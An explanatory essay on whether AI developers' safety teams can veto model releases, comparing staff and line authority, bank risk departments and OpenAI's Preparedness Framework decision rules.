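# Can an AI Safety Team Veto a Release? Staff and Line Authority at AI Developers

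## Line departments, staff departments and the authority between them

Companies commonly divide their departments into line and staff. A line department makes or sells the product and answers for the results, usually including the profit. A staff department advises or serves the line and senior management, and earns no revenue. AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train large AI models and sell access to them, have the same division. Each employs people who test models for danger, design safeguards and advise on release. Such a safety team earns no revenue, so in most respects it is a staff department, like finance. It most needs to influence the release decision, which is whether to make a model available outside the company or to refuse, delay or restrict it. A staff department ordinarily has no power to stop a release, but companies do give some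 staff departments additional powers.

In a company that makes dishwashers, the factory and the sales force are line departments. If the machines leak or don't sell, the factory manager and the sales director have to explain it to the chief executive. The accountants, the lawyers and the personnel office are staff. The lawyers may warn the sales director that a ten-year warranty promises too much, but under the ordinary rule of staff work, the sales director can offer it anyway.

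The usual justification for giving line managers the final decision is accountability. Schapman (1966), in *Parallel Evaluation and Promotion Programs for Staff Specialists*, a master's thesis on careers in staff departments, held that whoever answers for the result of a decision has the authority to make it, and that staff cannot force their judgment on that person. Schapman also repeated a warning from Koontz and O'Donnell's management textbook that staff propose plans others must carry out, so they can blame the line when a plan fails. A safety team that can block a launch but never answers for the lost sales seems open to the same complaint. The complaint is weaker than it looks, because the product head who launches a dangerous model does not bear most of the harm either, since it falls on strangers.

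The terms "line" and "staff" came from armies, where line officers command troops and staff officers plan, gather intelligence and organise supply. Early in the twentieth century, the industrial engineer Diemer wrote in *Factory Organization in Relation to Industrial Education* that factories had borrowed the staff principle from the military more or less unconsciously. The older pattern survived in places such as railway shops, where every order ran down one chain from the superintendent of motive power to the gang leader. Management writers such as Harrington Emerson and Frederick W. Taylor worked out which parts of a foreman's job specialists could take over.

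### How much power a staff department can hold

"Advisory" covers several arrangements that differ a good deal in practice. If a safety team finds that a new model gives real help to someone trying to break into a power company's computers, and the head of product wants to launch on Thursday, what happens next depends on which power the team holds.

| Power of the safety team | What the head of product must do | What happens if the team objects |
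|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Nothing, though asking is allowed | The launch goes ahead on Thursday, perhaps before the team has heard of it |
| Compulsory consultation | Obtain the team's report and consider it | The launch goes ahead on Thursday, with a warning on file |
| Required agreement | Obtain the safety lead's signature | The launch waits; if the two cannot agree, their common superior settles it |
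| Veto with override | Respect a refusal | The launch stops, unless a person whom the rules name for the purpose decides to release anyway |
| Veto without override | Respect a refusal | The launch stops until the team withdraws its refusal |

Compulsory consultation is useful even though the head of product still makes the decision. The safety team hears about the launch in time to test the model, and the head of product cannot claim afterwards not to have known about its concerns.

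Required agreement and a veto with override are harder to tell apart, since the chief executive can end up making the decision under either. When two managers fail to reach a required agreement, the chief executive picks a side, as in any other dispute between managers. Under a veto, the release has already been refused and the chief executive has to overrule the refusal personally, which is much easier for a board or a journalist to identify later.

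Required agreement is stronger than a veto in one respect. If a launch needs the safety team's signature, an unfinished test holds it up. A veto has no effect until someone uses it, and a team that has had the model for only four days may not know enough to refuse before the launch. A safety team's powers would be better drafted to combine the two, so that no launch goes ahead without a signature and only one named person can lift a refusal.

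It is difficult to create a veto inside a company that no one can override, because the board can usually change the company's rules or replace the person who keeps refusing.

The same team can also have different degrees of authority over different subjects. It might hold a veto over models that help with biological weapons but only a right to comment on models that flatter their users. It might be able to insist on a delay, or on release to a short list of customers, but have no say over whether the model is eventually released. The claim that a safety team has a veto is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the team can veto.

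### Functional authority, the exception to "staff only advise"

Textbooks that teach that staff only advise make an exception for functional authority, which is a staff department's delegated right to give the line binding instructions on one defined subject. Diemer had already described the arrangement as "absolute control over certain features, performances or functions common to all departments". The quality inspectors in the dishwasher company may have this authority. If so, they can reject a batch of door seals and the factory manager must accept the rejection, but they cannot tell the manager whom to hire or how many machines to build. Taylor made the inspector one of the specialised bosses on his shop floor. Today companies more often grant functional authority over subjects such as recruiting standards and expense claims.

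A safety team's right to stop a release, where it exists, is normally functional authority of this kind. It covers one subject, and somebody else has delegated it. CliffsNotes' *Concepts of Organizing*, a study guide for students, gives the example of a department head who lets an assistant sign off on expense reports. The assistant's directives then go out under the boss's line authority. A safety lead who blocks a model because it failed a test may likewise be using authority delegated by the chief executive, who can withdraw it. If the board delegated the authority, only the board can withdraw it, which is a good reason to check who signed the document before judging its terms.

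The word "functional" did not always imply a right to give binding instructions. Schapman quoted a management guide from the Standard Oil Company under which staff exercised "functional guidance" over the operating units. Staff recommended policies to the head of the enterprise. Once the head had approved a policy, they helped to write the procedures and gave technical advice on applying them. The chief of an operating unit never took orders from staff or answered to them. Diemer's functional officer, by contrast, could give instructions. A developer that gives its safety team "responsibility for" release testing could mean that the team can give binding instructions or that it can only advise.

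The doctrine that staff only advise was arguably never quite true. According to a management text reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Staffs set up a hierarchy within a hierarchy* (2019), an executive who follows staff advice keeps the legal authority, "but the judgment is that of the staff". If the line never took the advice, nobody could justify employing the staff, so any staff department that survives must be deciding something. Economists similarly distinguish formal authority, the right to decide under a rule or contract, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A purely advisory safety team whose chief executive always follows its advice may in effect decide many releases. But its power lasts only as long as the chief executive keeps following that advice, and the temptation to stop is greatest when following it would be expensive.

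### Dalton's study of staff and line managers

The account so far is doctrine, and researchers were slow to gather evidence on how staff and line managers actually treat each other. In 1966, *The Authority-Influence Role of the Functional Specialist in Management*, a study in the *Academy of Management Journal*, still described empirical work on relations outside the direct chain of command as scarce. The best-known exception is the American sociologist Melville Dalton's 1950 paper, "Conflicts Between Staff and Line Managerial Officers".

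Dalton studied three industrial plants in related industries, with between 4,500 and 20,000 employees. He gathered much of his material as a participant and through people he knew there, and added figures from personnel records. At one of the larger plants, for which he had complete data on age, the 36 senior staff officers averaged 42.9 years and the 35 line superintendents 48.7. The gap was much wider lower down, where junior staff averaged 31 and first-line foremen 48.5. The staff also had more schooling. Senior staff officers averaged 14.6 years, superintendents 13.1 and first-line foremen 10.5. Staff people left at between two and four times the rate of line people, which Dalton thought might reflect their frustration at not getting the status they had hoped for.

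So a foreman who had spent decades in the plant took advice on how to run it from a much younger graduate. Dalton attributed part of the conflict to this, and to the staff's visible ambition and constant need to prove that they were useful. His most important finding for a safety team is that the higher staff posts depended on line approval. Staff officers who wanted promotion needed senior line officers to think well of them, so they overlooked some rule-breaking or kept quiet about improvements that the line would not have welcomed.

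Staff faced similar career incentives outside Dalton's three plants. Schapman wrote that a specialist typically had to leave the specialty and become a line executive to keep rising in status and pay. He cited Dalton's later book, *Men Who Manage* (1959), which found that a far greater share of staff moved into line jobs than the reverse. Staff who hope to make that move are being asked to refuse requests from the departments that might hire them. Staff jobs are also easier to cut than line jobs. IBM reduced its own staff jobs from 7,000 to 3,000 in the 1980s.

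Three mid-century plants, observed largely by one man, are a thin basis for generalising about AI developers. The gaps in age and schooling between staff and line probably do not carry over at all, because AI researchers are often young and highly educated, as are the safety staff who test their models. Safety staff would still depend on line approval if the people who want the release had a say in the safety lead's pay, budget or next job. They do have one advantage over the plants' staff, since a good AI safety researcher today can probably find work at a rival developer, a government institute or a non-profit, and people who can leave are harder to pressure.

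### The departments of an AI developer

An AI developer has most of the departments of the dishwasher company, plus a large research department that designs and trains the models. Product and engineering teams turn the models into a chatbot, a coding tool or a service that other companies can build on, and a sales force sells these products to businesses. Infrastructure teams run the company's own data centres or rent space in others. The staff departments are finance, legal, personnel, security and public policy.

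Safety staff seldom all work in one team. Some measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Others train the model to refuse such requests, build filters that catch them, or do long-range research on how to control more capable systems. The teams' names and boundaries change often enough that outsiders can lose track. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and how OpenAI replied that the team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, still existed.

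Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, sorted these departments using the three lines model. The model, common in banking, separates people who take risks from those who check them and from independent auditors. Schuett put research and product development among the risk-takers. Responsibility starts with the lead of an individual project or product and rises to the executive in charge of research or of product development. Schuett advised against splitting it between several executives, since that can dilute it. The legal department belongs with the risk-takers if it is responsible for making the company comply with the law, but with the checkers if it only writes opinions and has no power to decide. Schuett also noticed that technical safety, ethics and policy teams, who might look like natural checkers, rarely thought of risk management as their job. Developers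 have since written many more procedures for testing models before release, but it is still reasonable to ask a safety team directly whether it sees risk management as its job.

Research is hard to classify under the old definitions because it often has no profit to answer for. A research group can spend a fortune on a training run and be judged on how capable the model turned out, while the revenue appears later in another department's accounts. Yet research makes what the company sells, and it controls scarce computing power and much of the most sought-after talent. By Schapman's test of accountability for results, it is a line department, and a safety team that negotiates with it is dealing with the line. It would be a mistake to treat research as a kind of in-house university just because it has no sales target.

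Some safety work is both staff and line work. Diemer thought that a staff department's work on a method ended when the company adopted it, and others then ran it from day to day. But engineers who build a filter to screen users' requests keep it running after it ships with the model. They get the complaint when it blocks a chemistry teacher's harmless question, and they have to fix it when it lets something dangerous through. For that part of their work they are a line team, because they make a component of the product and are responsible for how well it performs. This gives them a useful place in engineering discussions. But if they also advise on release, they are partly judging their own work, because whether the model is safe enough to launch depends on whether their filter is good enough. They are also under the same deadline as everyone else.

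Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July 2026 OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under a new vice-president role, while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. According to a Chinese-language report, Sina's *OpenAI安全系统负责人据悉将离职* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer told employees in a memo that the safety teams would report to the vice-president of research. There is a decent case for such a move, because safety staff who work beside researchers learn about a model earlier and can change how it is trained as well as object to the result. But it creates the problem Dalton described, because the safety lead may have to refuse a model built by people who now report to the same superior.

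### Revenue, command and refusal

Arguments about safety teams tend to conflate earning revenue, commanding staff and having the power to refuse. The sales force brings in money but commands nobody outside sales and has no right to stop a release. Research may earn nothing directly yet command a large part of the company. Lawyers earn nothing and command only other lawyers, but in many companies they must approve every important contract. Finance can hold up spending in much the same way. A safety team can therefore have the power to refuse a release without earning revenue. Its lack of revenue may still make that power uncomfortable to use, because each refusal costs money that other departments would have earned.

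A safety lead with a veto does not command the product team. The lead can refuse a release until the team builds a better filter, but cannot order the team to build one. This is a much smaller power than running the product team, and a chief executive can grant it without giving up control of the company's strategy. Putting a senior person in charge of safety does not in itself create a right of refusal. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) described the new post at OpenAI as one in charge of both research and safety teams. An executive in such a post can decide what the safety team tests and who leads it. If the same executive can also withdraw the team's refusal before it reaches the chief executive or the board, then the head of research in effect holds the veto over research's own models. To find out who can lift a refusal, one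 can ask whoever wrote the release procedure for the sentence that names that person, since an organisation chart records only who reports to whom.

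## How finance and bank risk departments say no without earning revenue

The finance department of the dishwasher company earns no revenue, yet the factory manager cannot buy a new press without its agreement. Banks go further and give a second staff department, risk management, the power to turn down loans that the sales side has found and wants to make. Researchers have measured the results more closely in banks than elsewhere, largely because banks keep good records of which loans went bad.

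### The powers of an ordinary finance department

Suppose the press costs $400,000. The company's approval schedule, which lists who may commit how much money, lets the factory manager sign for up to $50,000. Above that, the purchase needs a second signature from finance, and above $1 million it needs the board's. Without the right signature, the purchasing office won't issue an order and the payments clerk won't release the money. Finance can therefore refuse the purchase because its agreement is required.

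Managers can get around the schedule by splitting the purchase of the press into eight orders of $50,000, or by signing with the supplier before telling finance. By the time finance receives the invoice, the company owes the money, and refusing would mean breaking a contract. An AI product team puts the safety team in much the same position when it promises customers a launch date before safety testing is finished.

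Finance has less power over the budget than it appears to. It collects the departments' requests, challenges them and recommends a total, but the chief executive and the board decide. Its advice carries weight because it usually has the only figures that cover the whole company. Once the board has approved the budget, finance can refuse spending that isn't in it, though the chief executive can grant an exception with one email.

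Large companies also put a finance officer, the controller, inside each business unit. The controller reports both to the head of the unit and to the finance chief at headquarters. Most of the job is advising on prices, forecasts and whether a factory is profitable, but the controller can also refuse accounting entries. If the sales director wants to count in December a truckload of dishwashers that leaves in January, the controller can decline to record the sale and appeal to the finance chief. Working inside the unit lets the controller hear about trouble early. It also makes the controller somewhat less independent, because close colleagues have bonuses that depend on the December figure, so it matters a great deal which of the two bosses sets the controller's pay.

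The law gives the finance chief of a company listed in the United States a stronger power. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and the finance chief to each personally certify every quarterly and annual report. Each must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful. A finance chief who refuses to sign therefore holds up a proper filing, because the chief executive cannot sign in their place. The company can dismiss the finance chief, but it must announce the departure within four business days, and the successor will face the same penalties for falsely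 certifying the same accounts.

This comes close to a veto that no one can override, but it covers only whether the accounts are true. A finance chief who thinks an acquisition is reckless must still certify the quarterly report if it describes the acquisition honestly. Personal liability also doesn't always make people refuse. At HealthSouth, an American hospital company whose accounting fraud continued after the Act took effect, five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, while a jury acquitted the chief executive in 2005.

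Outside auditors can refuse to give a company's accounts a clean opinion, which is serious for a company that needs lenders and investors, but they cannot stop it from acting. Their weakness is that the company pays them and can replace them. The 2002 Act partly addressed this by making the board's audit committee, rather than the executives, responsible for hiring and overseeing the auditors of listed companies. A listed company that changes auditors must also disclose recent disagreements with the old ones.

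Apart from its advisory work, finance gets its power from controlling a step line departments cannot skip, such as a payment, an accounting entry or a filing. Its lack of revenue hardly matters at that step. A safety team could hold a similar position if engineers needed its signature to put a model on the company's servers.

### Mortgage approvals at a European bank

The best evidence that a staff department's refusals improve decisions comes from *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014), a study of 76,372 mortgage applications at a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Branch loan officers dealt with the customers and had incentives to lend as much as possible. Risk managers all worked in one city, never spoke to applicants, and were paid a fixed salary.

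For each application, the loan officer entered the customer's income and debts, the size of the loan and the value of the house. Software turned these into a credit rating, from 1 (best) to 12 (worst), and a loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a percentage of the house's value. If both were good enough, the loan officer could grant the loan alone. If the rating was very poor, the bank rejected the application automatically. A risk manager read the files in between and made the final decision, usually within a day or two. About 11% of the applications in the study, 8,512 in all, went to a risk manager.

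The risk managers turned down a 45-year-old couple who had no savings to put in, two expensive car loans and an old house whose repair costs were missing from the application. They accepted a 30-year-old couple who also had no savings and were both on temporary contracts, after the risk manager asked for their CVs and found top grades from top universities. Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications that reached them. The bank had an implicit understanding that they would accept a certain share, which kept them from protecting themselves by refusing everything.

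In May 2009 the bank started to require risk managers' approval for several combinations of rating and loan-to-value ratio that loan officers had previously handled alone. Berg used this change to compare similar loans with and without risk managers' involvement. The odds of default in the newly covered group fell by almost 60% relative to loans that the change did not affect. The raw default rates hide this effect because risk managers saw the riskier applications. Over two years, 3.18% of the loans they approved went into default, against 2.81% of those that loan officers granted alone.

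Berg also compared loans close to the new dividing line. After May 2009, a loan officer could still approve a loan for 90% to 100% of the house's value if the customer was rated 5, but the loan had to go to a risk manager if the customer was rated 6.

| Loans worth 90% to 100% of the house | Rated 5: share in default within two years | Rated 6: share in default within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2009 (loan officer decides both) | 9.36% | 14.15% |
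| From May 2009 (risk manager decides those rated 6) | 4.36% | 2.54% |

Customers with the worse rating defaulted more often than those with the better rating under the old rules, but less often under the new ones. The formal estimate is a fall of about two thirds in the odds of default at the line between the two ratings.

There is strong evidence that requiring risk managers' approval caused the drop. The drop appears at the bank's cutoff for requiring approval and starts in the month the bank introduced it, and bank staff confirmed to Berg that the cutoff was not used for pricing or anything else. Loan officers could avoid review by adjusting an application's figures until it no longer needed approval. Berg had records of the first figures each officer entered, and correcting for this reduced the estimated effect only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The effect was also about the same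 for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, so it probably did not come just from experienced risk managers correcting beginners.

The refusals seem to have made the bank money. If loans near the line would default 5% of the time, and refusing one in five lowers the rate to 2.5%, then about 15% of the refused loans would have defaulted. That is 7.5% a year, against a profit margin on such loans of roughly 1%. This assumes the whole improvement came from refusals. Some of it may have come from loan officers preparing better applications because they knew a sceptical colleague would read them, which would still be a benefit of the rule.

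In *Session on "Risk Management"*, a set of discussant's slides on Berg's paper, DeYoung (2014) reasonably questioned the wider value of the policy. The bank extended the risk managers' power during a downturn, when defaults were high, and doing so might not have been profitable in a boom. DeYoung also asked what happened to the bank's earnings, growth and loan officer turnover. Nobody can answer these questions from the default figures, and a chief executive deciding whether to give a safety team a veto will ask them too.

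The risk managers at this bank could not blame line managers for their own mistakes, as Koontz and O'Donnell feared staff would. When too many loans defaulted, people blamed risk management. The understanding about acceptance rates also limited how many applications it could refuse. A safety team that had a veto and was responsible only for preventing disasters would have much less reason to approve a release.

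### Stronger risk chiefs and safer banks

The risk managers in Berg's study decided one loan at a time. Their superiors, whom most banks now call chief risk officers, deal with the risks of the whole bank, and it is harder to tell whether they make a difference. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies that owned 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They read the companies' public filings and combined six facts about each into an index:

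- whether the bank had a risk chief at all
- whether the risk chief was an executive officer
- whether the risk chief was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk chief's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board committee for risk had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in the year. For the average bank, this was 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower in the following year, depending on the statistical model. For the average bank, a 13.2% reduction would mean a fall of about 4.1% instead of 4.7%.

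A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk chief and make cautious loans, so its caution could explain its lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks with high tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk departments over the next decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. To test for a causal effect, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. They also looked at the part of a bank's score that they could predict from changes at other banks of similar size, since those changes should not reflect its own appetite for risk. The link with lower tail risk remained in both tests. They still thought that powerful risk chiefs and general caution both played a part and were very difficult to separate. Their study therefore supports a causal effect, but less firmly than Berg's does.

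Two of their other results should worry anyone who plans to copy these banks. Banks with strong risk departments had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 but no better returns in ordinary years, so shareholders may see no benefit from a risk chief for a decade. And neither the risk chief's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight predicted lower tail risk on its own when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. The index as a whole did predict lower tail risk, but it is hard to say which part of it a company should imitate.

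*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that from July 2007 to the end of 2008, banks whose risk chief reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns than other banks, while banks whose risk chief reported to the chief executive had significantly worse ones. Neither having a risk chief on the executive board nor having a risk committee made a significant difference. A plausible explanation is that a chief executive who wants growth can quietly drop a warning that the board would have wanted to hear.

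Of the 85 banks whose reporting lines Aebi and colleagues knew, only seven had a risk chief who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so two or three unusual banks could have produced much of the result. The reporting lines were measured in 2006, before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused them. But the researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out other differences between banks whose risk chief reported to the board and the rest. The result is a reason to prefer a reporting line to the board only if doing so has few drawbacks.

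The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then provided something closer to an experiment. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and also with banks just below the size limits. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), a summary of the paper's later version, reported 120 such comparisons. Risk was significantly lower after the change in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%.

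Balasubramanyan and colleagues recorded only whether a bank had an executive with "risk" in the job title, because they could not tell from the filings whether that person was qualified or reported to the right people. Their results therefore don't show that risk chiefs are useless, since a bank can fill the post without giving its holder any power. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, a study in the *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, likewise found no fall in risk at banks that were legally required to set up a risk committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily did have lower risk, especially if its members knew more about the subject, but these may have been the more careful banks. Interviews for the study suggested that the committees did real monitoring but had limited time for it because of tasks required by regulators.

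Hiring a risk chief could even make things worse. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a finding by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin that banks that hired one between 1995 and 2010 went on to use more derivatives, financial contracts that can magnify losses. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin attributed this to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to take risks afterwards. AI executives who feel safer because they have hired a safety team could also take more risks, particularly if the team cannot stop them.

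### HBOS and the dismissal of Paul Moore

The British bank HBOS had a group risk department, a succession of Group Risk Directors and a version of the three lines model. *The failure of HBOS plc*, a report by the British financial regulators FCA and PRA, says that on 1 October 2008 the bank was close to being unable to pay its debts and asked the Bank of England for emergency funding. Lloyds took over HBOS, and the Treasury put £20.5 billion into the combined group. When a parliamentary inquiry reported on the collapse, the Treasury's stake was still worth £5 billion less than that, according to Bright Law's *Case study*.

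Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS until late 2004, when the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him. Moore told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that he had lost his job for warning the board that the bank's sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He also said that his successor had never worked as a risk manager. HBOS disputed his account. KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, investigated and found that Moore was not dismissed for being "excessively robust" in doing his job, according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, resigned from that post the month Moore testified.

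Whether Crosby dismissed Moore for his warnings is still in dispute, but there is much less dispute that Moore's department was weak. The regulator had known of problems with risk management at HBOS since the end of 2002, and the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers confirmed them. In December 2004, according to Compliance Monitor, the regulator found that group risk still lacked the influence it needed over the business. The regulator did not force the bank to give the department more power.

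The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in April 2013 that the risk department had low status compared with the lending divisions because of how the bank's leaders had designed it. Successive Group Risk Directors lacked experience in risk work and knew that their chances of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. Dalton had found much the same dependence among factory staff sixty years earlier.

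UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013) reported the Commission's estimate that losses in three divisions, Corporate, International and Treasury, would have made HBOS insolvent whatever happened to its funding. The Commission held HBOS's chairman and two successive chief executives mainly responsible. The Irish Times' *MPs urge executive bans for HBOS failure* reported that the Commission's chairman was surprised that the regulator had punished only Peter Cummings, who ran corporate lending.

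HBOS alone cannot show that a stronger risk department would have prevented the losses. In their report, the regulators put much of the blame on the board, which lacked banking experience and approved a flawed strategy. Such a board might have overruled a stronger risk director too. But HBOS does show that an outsider can learn little from the existence of a risk department, because its risk directors had the right title and position on the organization chart, and the lending divisions could still carry on as they liked.

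### Tools that the line came to need

Risk managers can also gain influence without any new right to refuse. *How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) follows risk managers at two large British banks over five years. At one, which the paper calls Saxon Bank, the risk managers built tools for analysing and reporting risk, changed them in response to business managers' feedback, and discussed the results with them in person. Business managers began to use the tools in their own planning and to involve the risk managers in important decisions. At the other, Anglo Bank, the risk managers put more effort into technically sophisticated models that non-specialists found hard to use, and their influence stayed narrower.

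Two banks are too few to show that the tools caused the difference, and a manager may be friendly to risk staff for many other reasons. But the mechanism makes sense. A lending manager who uses the risk department's figures to plan next year's business has to talk to the department while the plans are still easy to change. By the time a formal refusal is necessary, the manager has usually made promises to other people.

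For an AI safety team, the equivalent might be a test system that product engineers run every day because it also finds ordinary faults, such as a model that has become worse at following instructions. The engineers would then bring the team new models without being told to. But a team that keeps adjusting its tests to please their users may end up with tests that no model ever fails. The team would also lose this influence if the line built its own tools, so this influence is a poor substitute for a written power to refuse.

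### Counting loan defaults and counting AI harms

The mortgage study worked because the bank had many loans and many failures. About 900 of its roughly 31,600 mortgages defaulted within two years, and everyone agreed that a default essentially meant a payment 90 days late. If the risk managers had been too strict or too lenient, the bank could have found out fairly soon and adjusted its approval standards.

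An AI developer may make a dozen important releases in a year. Most will lead to no severe harm, with or without a safety team, so several years without such harm would provide little evidence about whether the team's refusals were wise. When severe harm does occur, its connection to one model may be unclear. For example, criminals who break into a hospital's computers may have used two chatbots, a program bought from other criminals and a password that a nurse had written down. Investigators would struggle to determine how the attack would have gone if one of the chatbots had not been released.

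The bank also had a selfish reason to listen to its risk managers, because it kept its mortgages instead of selling them to investors and so lost money on bad loans. Most of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company, so a safety team's refusal can be right for the world and still look like a loss in the company's accounts. In that case, the safety team can't use the risk managers' best argument, that the loans they refused would have lost money.

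An AI developer can copy the design of the bank's decision process without being able to count disasters. The bank set a threshold for sending risky cases to a second person, gave that person the final decision, and paid the two people differently. It also kept the figures that loan officers first entered, so that anyone could check later who had adjusted an application to avoid review. A developer would likewise need to record a model's first test results, so that nobody can avoid review by rerunning a test until the model scores just below the threshold.

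Smaller failures are common enough to count. A developer can track how often users get round a filter, how often the filter blocks harmless requests, and how many of the problems found after release the safety team had predicted. When the team holds back a model and a rival releases a similar one, the rival's experience gives a rough idea of what would have happened. These measures can show that a team is careless or overcautious, but they are much less useful for judging whether it would stop the release that matters most. The banking evidence has the same gap, since it is strongest for ordinary mortgages and weakest for the collapse of a whole bank.

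## Finding out who may stop a release at each developer

The large AI developers publish rules for their own releases, under names such as "preparedness framework" or "responsible scaling policy". Most of the text describes dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The passages on who decides are short and usually near the end, but they are the place to start for anyone judging whether a safety team can stop a release.

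### Six questions to ask of a company's rules

1. Who tests the model?
2. Who recommends for or against release?
3. Who makes the release decision?
4. Who may overrule that decision, in either direction?
5. Who must hear about the decision, and do they hear before or after the launch?
6. What happens if someone skips a step?

The second and third answers show where the safety team falls on the scale of staff powers, which runs from giving advice when asked to holding a veto. If the team's refusal stops the launch, the fourth answer shows who can overrule it.

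A safety team is weaker if the chief executive can release a model after the team has refused, and stronger if it can appeal to a board that can stop a model the chief executive has approved. The appeal is worth much less if the board hears of the dispute after the launch. The board can still take the model off the company's servers, but if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people will already have copies.

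If a policy says a board "may" review a decision, the board doesn't have to. A promise that "we will delay deployment" commits the company but gives no particular person the right to insist on the delay. It therefore helps to copy out the exact sentence that answers each question, with the document's version and date, and to leave a blank where no sentence does. Someone may still hold the power where there is a blank, because a board charter or an internal procedure may grant it. An outsider can't rely on a rule that the company keeps to itself, but an employee can ask for the internal procedure.

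### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) replaced a version from December 2023. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. It aims to prevent harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its decision rules apply only to those risks. For example, the 2025 version dropped persuasion as a category, so a model would not go through this procedure just because it was unusually good at manipulating voters.

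Several groups do the testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said in August 2026 that the research leaders for all three kinds of capability reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI did not name those leaders, so an outsider can identify the executive responsible for the tests but not the person who would first have to call a model dangerous.

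The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG considers whether the model has reached the framework's "High" level, at which it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. If it has, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards and how well they work. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

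The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair, who makes any final decision the SAG needs, and its members, whose one-year terms leadership can renew. Leadership can decide without the SAG taking part. Under Appendix B, the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it cannot block a release by never finishing its review.

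This puts the SAG slightly below compulsory consultation, because leadership would normally have the SAG's report before a release, but no rule requires leadership to wait for it.

The filibuster clause has a reasonable purpose, since a committee that could delay a launch by repeatedly asking for more tests would have an unintended veto. But the clause isn't limited to cases in which the SAG is slow, and OpenAI doesn't need it for emergencies because the framework has a separate fast track for risks that develop rapidly. A deadline would have prevented stalling just as well. For example, leadership could go ahead if the SAG had not reported within ten working days of receiving complete test results.

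The SAG does have the final say on a few smaller matters, which gives it limited functional authority. It decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm), and can request deeper tests of a model that may be close to the highest danger level, "Critical". The first power is the most useful because it makes it harder for a product team to declare its own model out of scope.

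A model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. The SAG is responsible for assessing whether they do, but leadership can reject its recommendation, so this rule doesn't give the SAG a veto. Suppose the SAG concludes that the filters on a new model are too easy to get round, but the chief executive approves the launch because the filters seem good enough. The chief executive hasn't clearly broken the rule. They disagree about what is sufficient, and Appendix B gives the chief executive the final decision.

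OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, so they could learn that leadership launched a model against the SAG's advice. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for the decision, but it has no explicit duty to disclose that leadership overruled the SAG.

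Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework, and OpenAI commits to investigating them and correcting any violations it confirms. This does little to protect the SAG's role, however, because leadership can reject the SAG's advice, or decide without it, and still comply with the framework.

### The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board

Only the board can overrule OpenAI's chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) consists of directors, whereas the SAG is part of management. Under Appendix B, the SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board may then reverse a decision or order a different course.

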